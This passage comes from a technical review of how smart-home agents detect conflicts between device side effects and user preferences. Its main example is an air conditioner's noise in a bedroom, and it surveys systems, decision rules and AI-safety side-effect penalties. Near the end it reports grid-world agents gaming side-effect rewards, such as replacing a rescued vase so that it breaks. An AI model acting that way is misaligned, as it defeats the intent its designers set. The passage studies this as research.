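| Emphasis | Which operations matter to the app | Turning the light on matters, turning it off later is optional |
| Condition | At what times the app uses the device | From 20:00 to 21:00 |

DepSys's vocabulary for effects includes temperature, humidity, light, odour, dust, air motion and "acoustic", which covers music and other continuous sound. It can therefore express both the noise and the draught of an air conditioner.

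In DepSys, the developer of a device's driver lists all the device's effects. An app's developer can declare a smaller set; otherwise, DepSys assumes the full list. Munir and Stankovic warn that the full list can make the system report too many conflicts. A shorter list can make it miss conflicts. For example, the developer of a cooling app is likely to declare only a lower temperature, omitting the noise that the driver's developer listed.

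DepSys compares apps two at a time. Apps that use different devices may conflict if they push the same property in opposite directions, as a humidifier and a dehumidifier do, or change it in different ways. Apps that share a device may conflict if they also emphasise different operations. In both cases, there is no conflict if the apps never run at the same time. Apps that affect different properties never conflict under these rules. If a cooling app declares only temperature and another app lowers sound, DepSys lets both run and reports no conflict. If the cooling app keeps the driver's full list of effects, the two apps have opposite declared effects on sound, and DepSys reports a conflict.

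When two apps conflict, DepSys uses priorities. By default, health apps come first, followed by security, entertainment and then energy, but the user can change this order. The user also sorts apps of the same kind into priority classes. Emphasis prevents some of the bad results of following priority alone. Suppose a security app turns the lights on at 8 pm to deter burglars and off at 9 pm, while an energy app keeps them on wherever it detects movement. At 9 pm, the security app's higher priority could leave people in the dark, but DepSys ignores its request to turn the lights off because switching off is optional for that app.

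DepSys also checks for missing declarations by comparing the effect, emphasis and condition in each device request with what the developer declared at installation. This catches an app that tries to control an undeclared lamp, but it would miss undeclared noise, because the request and the declaration both come from the app and DepSys doesn't check either against a sensor.

Munir and Stankovic evaluated DepSys without building the full system. They designed 35 apps and wrote their declarations but did not program them. Two apps picked at random had a 41% chance of conflicting, and among five apps the chance that at least two conflicted was 92%. They then took 34 days of sensor data from a home with two residents and worked out what ten of the apps would have done there. They counted about 71 conflicts a day, most of them over lights. In about 12 of the 71, one app's request was optional,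 so DepSys could ignore it where a system based only on priority might have obeyed it.

These figures measure how often the apps' declared behaviours conflict. The residents never lived with the apps, so the figures don't show how often a conflict would have bothered them. The test also couldn't detect a conflict between cooling a room and keeping it quiet for its own sake, because none of the 35 apps is meant to keep a room quiet.

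### Inferring effects from everyday descriptions

Experts are slow to declare device effects by hand, so *Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Dong and Bouguettaya, 2021) extracts them automatically from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts. It collects ConceptNet's phrases for what a device is used for and what it is capable of, such as "cool a room" for an air conditioner.

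The researchers also wrote short lists of phrases that suggest a rise or a fall in each of eight properties, including temperature and sound. A language model called BERT turns every phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two phrases with vectors v and w is

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the similarity exceeds 0.6, the system records an effect. "Cool a room" scores 0.713 for temperature, so the system records that an air conditioner lowers the temperature.

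The system then adapts this general knowledge to one home by grouping devices by room and using the resident's trigger-action rules to learn which properties trigger which devices. It also settles ambiguous effects. For example, ConceptNet's descriptions suggest that an open window may either warm or cool a room. If the resident's rules imply a preferred temperature of 24 °C and the air outside is warmer than that, the system records that opening the window raises the temperature. EUPont has no such condition for an open window.

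Sensors in the home, attached to things such as doors, lamps and appliances, record when each device is in use. The algorithm looks for devices that run at the same time in the same room, then checks whether they affect the same property. The sensors don't measure the resulting changes in the room, such as sound or temperature, so the data can't be used to confirm that an inferred effect is real.

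Huang and colleagues tested the method on two weeks of records from a flat with 84 sensors, where an older person lived alone. The records contained no conflicts, so they added more devices that affect the environment and had two experts judge the results. Precision, the share of reported conflicts that were real, was 0.81. Recall, the share of real conflicts that were reported, was 1, giving a combined F1 score of 0.89.

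The perfect recall is weak evidence because the experts appear to have labelled only the conflicts that the algorithm reported. If so, a conflict it missed could not have lowered the score.

In one false alarm, the system flagged a conflict between an air conditioner and a kettle because "heating water" is similar in meaning to a rise in temperature. It made the same mistake with an iron. Both devices give off heat, but too little to matter to the room, and the method doesn't measure the size of an effect. Huang and colleagues added filters that discard objects with little effect on the environment and cases where the room is already at the preferred temperature. On ten simulated homes, the filtered version reached a precision of 0.72, again with a recall of 1.

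Like EUPont, the approach favours main effects, because a phrase about what a device is used for describes its purpose. Phrases about what a device can do could include noise, but only if a contributor thought to mention it.

### Measuring effects with sensors

Sensor readings could reveal effects that nobody has described. An app's code may switch on a heater without containing any reference to temperature, so the code doesn't specify what the app does to the room. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) addresses this problem with IoTSeer, a system that collects traces from devices to fit a model of their physical behaviour to a particular home. IoTSeer labels each influence as intended or unintended, which is close to the distinction between a main effect and a side effect. It then searches for a situation in which the apps break security policies that use these labels.

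Sensor data can also mislead an agent about a device's side effects. Suppose an agent has a microphone by the bed and a log of when the bedroom air conditioner ran. It could estimate the machine's noise by subtracting the average noise level when the machine was off from the average when it was on. But people run air conditioners on hot evenings, when more people may also be talking in the street. The agent would then wrongly attribute some of the noise from their voices to the air conditioner.

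A better method is to switch the machine on and off at random moments and compare the readings. If noise readings in the same state vary with a standard deviation of s decibels, the difference between n readings with the machine on and n with it off has a standard error of

s · √(2/n).

With s = 4, a single pair of readings has a standard error of 5.7 decibels, which is small enough to detect an air conditioner that takes the bedroom from 25 to 50 decibels. Detecting a quiet fan that raises the level by only 4 decibels takes about ten pairs, which reduce the standard error to 1.8. The agent should run these tests while nobody is trying to sleep, since each one makes the noise that the user wants to avoid.

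Rare effects are harder to find. If a machine rattles a shelf in one of every hundred runs, there is a 74% chance that the shelf won't rattle in the first thirty (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). After a month of nightly use, the agent would probably have no record of the rattle. It should treat the lack of a record as weak evidence that the machine is harmless, and be more cautious the more damage a rare effect could do.

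An effect that no sensor measures won't appear in the sensor data, however often it occurs. For example, neither of IoTGPT's two test homes had a sound sensor listed. Draughts, smells and glare would also go unrecorded in many homes. The agent can still learn of such effects from complaints or guess at them from corrections, but a log of when the user switched a device off won't show why.

### Where cooling and noise fit among known conflicts

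Researchers have given similar conflicts many different names. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* sorts them into five types and classifies 30 earlier works by the types they cover:

| Type of conflict | When it arises | Works that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation | Two rules give one device incompatible commands, such as on and off | 23 |
| Preference | Two rules give the same command different values, such as 20 °C and 25 °C | 8 |
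| State impact | One rule changes a device's state, which triggers or disables another rule | 15 |
| Direct environment impact | One rule changes the room, which triggers or disables another rule | 12 |
| Indirect environment impact | Two rules use different devices that affect the same property | 7 |

The air conditioner that makes a quiet room noisy fits none of these types, because each definition requires two rules. Despite its name, "preference conflict" refers to two settings for one device. The case in IoTGPT involves one request, one device and a table entry recording that the user likes low noise.

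A small change to the household would bring the case into the taxonomy. Suppose the home also has a rule that turns on a lamp when the bedroom gets loud, meant for a crying baby. The air conditioner could then trigger the lamp. This is a direct environment impact conflict, which the survey defines by the condition

Eff ∩ trig ≠ ∅,

where Eff is the set of properties that the first rule's device affects and trig is the set of things that trigger the second rule. Here, Eff is {temperature, sound} and trig is {sound}, so the two sets overlap. If the device's description omits sound, they don't, and the system misses the conflict. The taxonomy therefore depends on complete effect lists as much as an ontology does.

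The condition for an indirect environment impact conflict is also an overlap, but between the effects of two devices. It does not depend on the direction of those effects, so a fan and an air conditioner that both cool the same room would count as a conflict. A system that used only this condition would produce many false alarms.

According to the survey, coverage is patchy because existing models leave out side effects, users' preferences, priorities, and aspects of space and time. The survey gives no separate count for side effects. The figure of eight works under "preference" also overstates how much attention preferences have received, since that type concerns the values in commands, not how a person wants the room to be. One approach in the survey comes closer by modelling how much each appliance changes a property and what state of the environment the user expects. An agent would have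 to compare these two in the cooling case.

### Conflicts as paths through a graph

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026), the most recent of these systems, combines declared effects with a language model. It stores a home as a knowledge graph, a network whose points stand for rooms, devices, rules and properties and whose links stand for the relations between them. The most important link, AFFECTS, runs from something a device can do, such as heating, to the device state or room property that this changes.

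SHACR distinguishes three classes of conflict:

- In a logical conflict, two rules set the same device to incompatible values. For example, one rule turns on the air conditioner to cool the room and another turns it off to save energy.
- In a semantic conflict, one rule changes a property of the room and thereby sets off another. A heater warms the room until a motorised window opens, the room cools, and the heater starts again.
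- In a physical conflict, a longer chain through several kinds of things leads to an unsafe result. A robot vacuum passes a motion sensor in the hall, the sensor sets a flag meaning that someone is at home, and another rule responds to the flag by unlocking the front door.

The vacuum's movement past the sensor is a side effect of cleaning, and no rule mentions it. In the graph it is one AFFECTS link, which completes a path from the cleaning schedule to the lock. The heater and the window have a shorter path:

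```
heating rule → action → heating → AFFECTS → room temperature
window rule  → trigger → room temperature
```

Both lines end at the same property, so software can find the connection before either rule runs and show the user the path as an explanation.

A path exists only if someone or something has added its links. When SHACR loads a home's configuration, it creates the AFFECTS links from device documentation and an analysis of the rules. Marghalani and colleagues list five room properties: temperature, humidity, illuminance, airflow and smoke. Airflow would cover draughts, but the list omits noise, as does the air conditioner's entry in IoTGPT.

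In SHACR, a language model makes the final judgement about conflicts, although Marghalani and colleagues describe detection as deterministic graph traversal. An earlier version used a fixed database query and could detect only logical conflicts. In the final version, software retrieves the part of the graph that concerns one apartment, and Claude Sonnet 4 decides which rules conflict and why. SHACR then suggests a repair and applies it only if the user approves.

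The test used 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments. The researchers took the rules from public collections and adapted them where necessary, and 88 of them were involved in a conflict. To measure what the graph contributes, they gave the same language model the text of the rules without the graph:

| Information given to the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
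| Graph | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Rule text and seven worked examples | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Graph and seven worked examples | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The graph helped mainly by raising recall. Without it, the model missed more than half of the conflicting rules, because the text doesn't show that a vacuum sets off a motion sensor or that a camera is powered through a particular plug. A stronger model might guess more of these links from general knowledge, but its input would still have to specify which plug the camera uses.

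The score of 0.95 is probably too favourable. Four of the seven examples show harmless pairs of rules that resemble the false alarms SHACR produced in the same set of apartments. Marghalani and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect precision is probably optimistic for real homes. The F1 of 0.79 obtained without examples is a better guide.

Of the three conflict types, SHACR was worst at detecting semantic conflicts, which are the most relevant to side effects on a room. Without examples, it found 16 of 31 semantic conflicts, a recall of 0.52, compared with 0.89 for logical conflicts and 0.77 for physical ones. The misses were concentrated in apartments with long chains of environmental effects. Marghalani and colleagues think the main way to improve is to model room properties more completely.

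### One action against one preference

SHACR would not report the cooling problem even with a complete set of AFFECTS links. If noise were added to the graph, a path would run from the cooling rule to the bedroom's noise level and end there, because no other rule refers to that noise. Similarly, DepSys needs a second app, and a lock on noise does nothing until another device has claimed the property.

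This gap is easier to fix than missing effects, because a designer can store the preference in the form the method already compares. In DepSys, this could be a dummy app with an imaginary device and the declared effect "acoustic: decrease". Under Wilson's scheme, it could be a lock on the bedroom that lets devices lower the noise at night but not raise it. In SHACR, the preference could become a point in the graph with a link to the noise level. Each change would let the system compare an action directly with a preference, as a query over effect records does. No published test of these systems includes such a case, so how well this would work is unknown.

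The lock would produce many alarms because it would stop even the quiet fan, as well as the air conditioner. A limit of 30 decibels would allow the fan but block the air conditioner.

DepSys would settle each conflict by priority. Munir and Stankovic class most of their heating and cooling apps under energy, which has the lowest priority by default. An app that protects sleep would naturally go under health, which has the highest. DepSys would therefore keep the bedroom quiet every night, even if it were 32 °C and the user would gladly put up with the noise.

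## Weighing or ranking the competing preferences

DepSys uses a fixed priority that does not depend on how hot the room is, so better data about the air conditioner would not make DepSys run it on a 32 °C night. An agent that knows what each action does to a room still needs a rule for choosing among the actions, and the common rules lead to different choices even in a small example.

### A bedroom with four options

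Suppose a user's ideal bedroom is at 22 °C and 30 decibels. The agent has four options. The figures are illustrative and give the temperature the person feels and the total sound level at the bed:

| Option | Felt temperature | Noise | Degrees above ideal (t) | Decibels above ideal (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: air conditioner on high | 22 °C | 50 dB | 0 | 20 |
| B: air conditioner in quiet mode | 24 °C | 38 dB | 2 | 8 |
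| C: fan | 26 °C | 35 dB | 4 | 5 |
| D: nothing | 28 °C | 30 dB | 6 | 0 |

The least controversial rule is dominance. Option a dominates option b if

t(a) ≤ t(b) and n(a) ≤ n(b), with at least one of the two strictly smaller.

If the home also had an old portable unit that cooled the room to 25 °C at 45 decibels, quiet mode would dominate it because quiet mode is both cooler and quieter, so the agent could ignore the unit. The best argument for dominance is that it doesn't require comparing degrees with decibels, so it holds for everyone who shares this ideal, however they feel about noise. But it often leaves several options to choose from. Among the home's four actual options, each cooler one is also louder, so none dominates another.

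Searches over many possible settings have the same limitation. Zhang, Hamida and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Interactive Effects Between Thermal Comfort and Acoustic Quality*, used questionnaires and sensor readings from a Hong Kong university library to predict students' satisfaction and concentration under 8,000 combinations of temperature, humidity and background noise. They then searched for combinations that no other combination beat on both measures. The search produced a range of 22.6 to 24.8 °C and 45.0 to 48.5 decibels, and someone would still have to choose a setting within it.

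### The weighted sum

A weighted sum combines the two shortfalls into one cost, and the agent chooses the option with the lowest:

cost(a) = t(a) + w · n(a).

Here w is the trade-off rate, the number of degrees of cooling the user would give up to avoid one decibel. If w is 0.3, ten extra decibels are as bad as three extra degrees. The four costs are 20w for A, 2 + 8w for B, 4 + 5w for C and 6 for D. Option A is therefore best when w is below 1/6, B when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and D when w is above 1/2.

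The main argument for the weighted sum is that it reflects how much each option helps or harms each preference. A large gain in quiet can outweigh a small loss of cooling, and every improvement raises the total. The agent's choices are also consistent, since removing an option it wouldn't have chosen never changes its choice.

No other option dominates the fan, yet it is not the best choice for any value of w. Alternating nightly between quiet mode and no cooling would leave the room, on average, 4 degrees and 4 decibels above the ideal. The fan leaves it 4 degrees and 5 decibels above, so either quiet mode or no cooling always has a better weighted sum. A slightly quieter fan, at 33 decibels, would be best for w between 0.4 and 2/3.

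However, a person experiences each night separately, and someone who can tolerate a little heat and a little noise, but not much of either, might sensibly want the fan. The weighted sum can't represent this preference because it treats the sixth degree of excess heat as no worse than the first. If the penalty is t² + (w · n)² instead, large shortfalls count disproportionately, and the fan is best for w between about 0.55 and 0.89.

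### Strict priority and slack

Strict priority ranks the properties and compares options on the most important one first. With temperature first, the agent prefers a to b if

t(a) < t(b), or t(a) = t(b) and n(a) < n(b).

This gives A, the air conditioner on high. Putting noise first gives D, no cooling at all. With strict priority, the user only has to rank the properties, without giving numbers, and the agent can explain its decision in one sentence. The method also suits cases where people don't want any trade-off, such as keeping a smoke alarm on even if its light is annoying.

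A strict ranking is usually too rigid for comfort preferences. If the home had a device that brought the room to 22.1 °C at 31 decibels, an agent that ranked temperature above noise would still choose the air conditioner at 50 decibels to get a tenth of a degree closer to the preferred temperature.

Adding slack fixes this. The agent keeps every option whose temperature is within δ degrees of the coolest available and chooses the quietest of them:

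minimise n(a) among options with t(a) ≤ t_min + δ.

With 2 °C of slack, A and B remain, and the agent would choose B because it is quieter. With 4 °C, it would choose the fan. The argument for slack is that people barely mind small differences in their top priority, and they can more easily say how many degrees they could spare than how many degrees a decibel is worth. Researchers have also used slack to limit side effects in planning.

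The designer has to measure the slack from the best option, as the formula does, not between pairs of options. If the agent compares two options at a time and ignores any temperature difference of 2 °C or less, it will prefer B to A, C to B and D to C, because each is quieter than the one before and only 2 °C warmer. But it will also prefer A to D, because a difference of 6 °C is too large to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on the order in which the agent compares the options.

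Oddly, even in the correct version, the agent can change its choice when it loses an option it was never going to use. If the high setting breaks, the coolest option left is quiet mode at 24 °C, so the 2 °C of slack extends to 26 °C and the agent switches from quiet mode to the fan.

### Precedence orders with argumentation

A research group at Middlesex University built a priority system with exceptions and ran it in a laboratory furnished as a home. The system uses argumentation, a family of methods for deciding which arguments to accept when some attack others, as Homola, Patkos and colleagues describe it in *Resolving conflicts in knowledge for ambient intelligence*. In a home, each argument is a chain of rules that ends in a command, such as turning a light on.

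Oguego, Augusto and colleagues, in *Using argumentation to solve conflicting situations in users' preferences*, apply three criteria in a fixed order when two arguments lead to opposite commands:

1. Specificity: the argument that rests on more information wins, provided it includes everything the other one uses.
2. User preference: if neither argument is more specific, the one that serves the user's higher-ranked preference wins.
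3. Persistency: if the ranking doesn't settle the matter either, the device stays as it is.

Users give each preference a number through a simple menu. In one demonstration, a user, Sara, ranks comfort at 7 and light at 6. A pressure pad detects that she has been in bed for 30 seconds, and a motion sensor detects no movement. One rule would leave the bedroom light on so she can move safely, while another would turn it off so she can sleep. Neither rule is more specific, so the system uses her ranking and turns the light off. In another demonstration, a user changes the ranking while the system is running, and the light then stays on.

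A two-hour laboratory run covered all three criteria. The system settled a bedroom conflict by specificity, a corridor conflict by the user's ranking and a shower-room conflict by persistency. For each conflict, the user could click on the result to see which criterion had decided it. These demonstrations show that the method works with real sensors and switches, but Oguego and colleagues did not test whether residents liked the decisions.

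The method could handle cooling against quiet in the same way. Suppose one rule turns the air conditioner on when the room is hot and the user values coolness, and another keeps it off when the room is hot and the user values quiet. Each rule has a condition that the other lacks, so the ranking determines which one applies, and the agent ends up with either A or D. Only the order of the numbers in the menu matters, not their size. Ranking quiet at 7 and coolness at 6 has the same effect as ranking them at 9 and 1.

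A designer can handle extreme cases by letting more specific rules override general ones. For example, one rule could keep the air conditioner off whenever someone is in bed, and another could turn it on when someone is in bed and the room is above 30 °C. The second rule is more specific, so it would take precedence on a very hot night regardless of the ranking. This would correct DepSys's behaviour at 32 °C, but someone has to write each exception in advance.

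Persistency is a questionable way to break ties here. If the user ranks quiet and coolness equally, the air conditioner will stay on or off all night depending on whether it was on at bedtime.

### Hard limits

A hard limit excludes every option that is worse than some fixed level on one property, and the agent then does the best it can on the other:

minimise t(a) among options with n(a) ≤ N.

A limit of 35 decibels (N = 5 above the ideal) leaves two options, running the fan and doing nothing, so the agent chooses the fan, which no trade-off rate could select. The best argument for hard limits is that health guidance and noise laws already use them, as in the WHO's guideline of 30 decibels for bedrooms at night. A user can also state a limit without thinking about trade-off rates.

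The disadvantage is that a small change in the limit can greatly change the outcome. A limit of 38 decibels allows quiet mode, which keeps the room 2 °C cooler than the fan does. At a limit of 34, the fan is one decibel too loud, so only D remains and the user lies awake at 28 °C.

Sometimes no option meets the limit, for instance when traffic alone exceeds it. Control engineers deal with this by turning the limit into a steep penalty. With a 35-decibel limit, the cost becomes

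t(a) + ρ · max(0, noise(a) − 35),

where ρ is the penalty for each decibel over the limit. The four options then cost 15ρ, 2 + 3ρ, 4 and 6. For every ρ above 2/3, the fan is cheapest, just as it is under the hard limit. If every option breaks the limit, a large ρ leads the agent to the one that breaks it least.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues measured how much it matters whether comfort is treated as a hard limit or a weighted penalty in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, where the controller had to save electricity while keeping the temperature within a comfortable range. One version added a weighted penalty for discomfort to the energy cost, at twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. The other treated the range as a hard limit. They tested both versions with one controller that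 plans using a model of the building and two that learn by trial and error.

Compared with the largest weight, the hard limit raised energy use by 7% for the planning controller and by 30% and 33% for the two learning controllers. It also reduced discomfort by 11% to 43%. At the largest weight, the three weighted controllers differed by at most 2% in energy use, so the rule and the weight affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

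Enforcing the temperature range strictly took a lot of energy. Liebeskind and colleagues measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for an hour. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took less than 0.6 kilowatt-hours for the whole house. Replacing the largest weight with the hard limit in the planning controller took about 13 kilowatt-hours for each kelvin-hour avoided. Even with the hard limit, no controller kept the house within the range all the time, because the simulated weeks could start with the house already outside it.

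The study covers one house, with heating and no noise, so its percentages don't carry over to a bedroom air conditioner, but the four-option example supports the same conclusion. If a better measurement showed that the air conditioner on high produces 47 decibels instead of 50, option A would be best for w up to 0.22 instead of 0.17. That wouldn't change the best option for most users, whereas switching from "temperature first" to "noise first" takes the agent from full cooling to none. Even if a designer measures every device carefully, an arbitrary choice of rule would therefore still determine much of the outcome.

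### Minimax regret

The weighted sum requires a value for w, and an agent may know only a range. Minimax regret is a rule for this situation. The regret of an option at a given w is how much more it costs than the best option at that w. The agent finds each option's largest regret over the range and chooses the option for which this is smallest:

minimise over a: max over w of [cost(a, w) − min over b of cost(b, w)].

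Suppose w could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Each option's cost is a straight line in w, which means that its largest regret is always at one end of the range, so the agent only has to check two values:

| Option | Cost at w = 0.1 | Regret | Cost at w = 0.6 | Regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| C | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
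| D | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Quiet mode has the smallest worst-case regret, equivalent to 0.8 °C. The argument for this rule is that it protects the user from a serious mistake without requiring the agent to know their exact preferences or how likely each value of w is. Running the air conditioner on high for someone with w = 0.6, for example, would be worse than the best choice by the equivalent of 6 °C.

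Critics object that the rule gives an unlikely extreme as much influence as a likely value. If the agent has some idea of the probabilities, it can use the average w in the weighted sum instead. If all values from 0.1 to 0.6 are equally likely, the average is 0.35, which also gives quiet mode.

The best choice also depends on the range. If it runs only from 0.1 to 0.2, the air conditioner on high is better than quiet mode, because its worst regret is 0.4 rather than 0.8. An agent could narrow the range by asking the user, although each question burdens them.

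### Building control that includes noise

Few building controllers take noise into account. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Building Climate Control for Mitigating Heat Pump Noise Pollution*, say that theirs is the first study to reduce heat pump noise through the way a building's climate control operates. Their controller combines a hard limit with a weighted sum. It has to keep the house between 19 and 24 °C, and within that range it minimises

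energy cost + η · noise cost,

where η has the same role as w. The noise comes from the fan of the outdoor unit, so it mainly disturbs people outside or next door. In the simulation, the unit produces 40 decibels at 20% of its maximum power and 60 decibels at 70% or more, so running it gently for longer can be much quieter.

Li and colleagues tried two formulas for the noise cost. One divides the heat pump's sound level by the background level. The other counts only the decibels by which the heat pump exceeds the background. They simulated a week at several values of η and reported the results for the largest reduction in noise cost under each formula:

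| | Ratio to background | Excess over background |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in energy cost | 8.89% | 3.50% |
| Reduction in sound level, 10 pm to 7 am | 1.51 dB | 6.15 dB |
| Reduction in time when the heat pump is the dominant sound | 1.54 hours a day | 3.39 hours a day |

Counting only the excess of the heat pump's noise over the street's made the nights much quieter, for less money, than using the ratio of the two. Nobody can hear a 40-decibel pump in a 50-decibel street, but its ratio is 0.8, so the controller still spends money on making it quieter. Its excess is zero, so the excess formula concentrates the effort on the hours when people would notice the difference.

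A designer who chooses a weighted sum must still decide what to add up. Most home agents would have to decide this for a bedroom, where the background noise level changes through the night. Li and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation and assumed that it could predict the background noise.

Their combination of rules also makes sense for a home agent. A hard limit can exclude what is unhealthy or unacceptable, and a weighted sum can choose among the rest. In the bedroom, a 40-decibel limit would exclude running the air conditioner on high. Quiet mode would then be the best option if w is below 1/2, and no cooling would be best if w is above 1/2.

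### Whether degrees and decibels can be added

A weighted sum can combine degrees and decibels because the trade-off rate w is in degrees per decibel, so w · n is a number of degrees and the sum has a single unit. The common objection that adding the two is as meaningless as adding metres to seconds therefore fails as arithmetic. Engineers routinely combine different quantities this way. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), for example, combines power in watts with discomfort, using scaling factors to keep one term from dominating the other.

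Two experiments suggest that people have an at least roughly stable trade-off rate for w to represent, contrary to a more serious version of the objection.

In *Relative importance of temperature, draft, noise and window area in offices*, Gunnarsen and Santos (1998) put 30 people from the Philippines in small climate chambers for three hours at a time. In some sessions, a participant who asked for a cooler room also got a louder recording of an air conditioner. Participants could experiment until they found the balance they liked best. On average, one degree of cooling was worth about 7 decibels, which makes w about 0.14.

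Clausen, Carrick and colleagues (1993), in *A Comparative Study of Discomfort caused by Indoor Air Pollution*, had 16 people spend a minute in each of two chambers, one warm and one with road traffic noise, and say which they would rather be in. One extra degree was as unpleasant as 3.9 extra decibels, so w, the number of degrees equivalent to one decibel, was about 0.26. The researchers describe their straight-line fit as a crude first approximation.

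These averages fall on either side of 1/6. With w = 0.14, the best option in the bedroom example is the air conditioner on high, and with w = 0.26 it is quiet mode. Both averages are well below 1/2, the weight at which an agent should leave the room hot. However, both experiments concerned daytime offices, and a person trying to sleep may well give up more cooling for quiet.

The experiments also show that w isn't constant. The equation that Gunnarsen and Santos fitted to their noise data implies that, after three hours in a room that is too warm,

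w = 0.0000907 · N² / (T − 25.15),

where N is the noise in decibels and T is the temperature. At 27 °C, w is about 0.18 in a room at 60 decibels and 0.24 at 70 decibels. At 29 °C and 60 decibels, it is only 0.08. People mind an extra decibel more when the room is already loud, and less when they are very hot.

Other evidence shows that a simple sum leaves things out. In 381 valid questionnaires from the Hong Kong library, Zhang and colleagues found that temperature, humidity and background noise interacted in their effects on overall satisfaction, so the effect of one depended on the level of another. Students also rated the group-study areas as noisier than the self-study areas, but sound meter readings did not confirm this. The researchers suggest that the type of sound matters as well as its level. *Multidimensional Psychological Evaluation of Air Conditioner Sounds and Prediction via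 Correlation Parameters* makes the same point about air conditioners.

All this counts against using a single w for every room and every sound, but it does not favour strict priority, which also trades one preference against the other. With the four options here, putting temperature first leads to the same choice as any w below 1/6, so the agent treats a decibel as nearly worthless even though nobody decided that it should. A weighted sum is a reasonable approximation when the options are fairly similar and w suits the context. When an option is extreme on some property, a limit or a penalty that rises faster than the shortfall is safer.

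### Adding options

Many conflicts between cooling and quiet are severe only because the agent considers too few options. Without quiet mode, the agent in the example would have to choose between cooling at 50 decibels, using a fan that leaves the room at 26 °C, and doing nothing. Under minimax regret, it would choose the fan. Adding quiet mode reduces the user's loss from 4.5 to 2.8 if w is 0.1, and from 7.0 to 6.8 if w is 0.6.

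Acting earlier can help more. Suppose the agent runs the air conditioner on high from nine until eleven and then turns it off, and the bedroom averages 25 °C overnight at 30 decibels. This fifth option, E, is 3 degrees and 0 decibels above the ideal. It dominates both the fan and doing nothing, and it has the lowest cost for every w above 0.15. The air conditioner still makes noise, but while the user is awake and perhaps watching television. How well this works depends on how slowly the room warms up.

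The heating simulations by Liebeskind and colleagues support planning ahead. The house's ordinary controller didn't heat in advance, and about half of the discomfort occurred within two hours of a change in the comfortable range, for example when the family came home. The planning controller with a hard limit had forecasts of these changes. It used 8% less energy than the ordinary controller and reduced discomfort by 93%. Its forecasts were exact, which a real home's would not be.

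An agent can choose only among the options it considers, whatever rule it uses to weigh or rank preferences. IoTGPT picks a device before it consults the preference table, so it would have to keep several devices under consideration until then to compare all the options in the example.

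## Avoiding side effects unless the user has accepted them

The rules for weighing preferences work only on effects the agent has listed and preferences it has stored. People at home care about many more things than a preference table can hold, such as the cat staying indoors and the freezer staying on. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose that, by default, the agent should limit every change nobody asked for, including changes it has no particular reason to think harmful.

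### The argument from incomplete objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early and widely cited statement of this position. Its example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and the designer may not be able to list every such disruption.

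An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its surroundings implicitly treats all the others as unimportant, so it may do major damage to them for a tiny gain on its task. IoTGPT has this problem when it has no noise entry.

Amodei and colleagues expect unlisted changes to be harmful on average because the present state of a home or office may already reflect what people want. This is only partly true of a hot bedroom. By asking for cooling, the user has said that the temperature is wrong, but the rest of the room is presumably as they like it. Amodei and colleagues also note that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

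"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes, among other approaches, penalising "change to the environment", which requires a way to measure change. That measurement can depend on how the agent represents the room. For instance, a spinning fan could count as either constant or continuously changing.

### What the agent compares the room with

Later researchers turned the proposal into formulas. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step the reward

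r(s, a) − β · d(s₁; s₁′),

where r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state that the action leads to, s₁′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the distance between the two, and β sets how cautious the agent is. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds, and each has a counterpart in a home:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. An agent with this baseline also resists changes that other people make. In one test, a sushi dish travelled along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner, and under two of the three distance measures the agent took it off the belt. A home agent might close a window that the user had just opened.
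- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. It took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A home agent might cool the bedroom, get credit for it and then heat the room again.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both faults in the tests.

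Under the stepwise baseline, "doing nothing" once an air conditioner is running means leaving it on, so its noise becomes part of the baseline. The agent receives a penalty for the minute in which it starts the machine but none for the next eight hours. If the machine was already on at bedtime, the agent never receives a penalty. A designer could instead define inaction as "all devices off", but that baseline would be wrong for a freezer, which needs to stay on.

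### Relative reachability

For the distance d, Krakovna and colleagues measure how much harder it has become to reach other states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that a plan π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states s:

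d(s₁; s₁′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s₁′; s) − R(s₁; s), 0).

Averaging makes the penalty grow with the damage. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

The table below shows the loss for one state, the room as it was before the action, with γ = 0.99 as in the experiments. It assumes that a step lasts one minute and that a cooled room takes an hour to warm up again.

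| Change | Time to undo it | Reachability afterwards | Loss |
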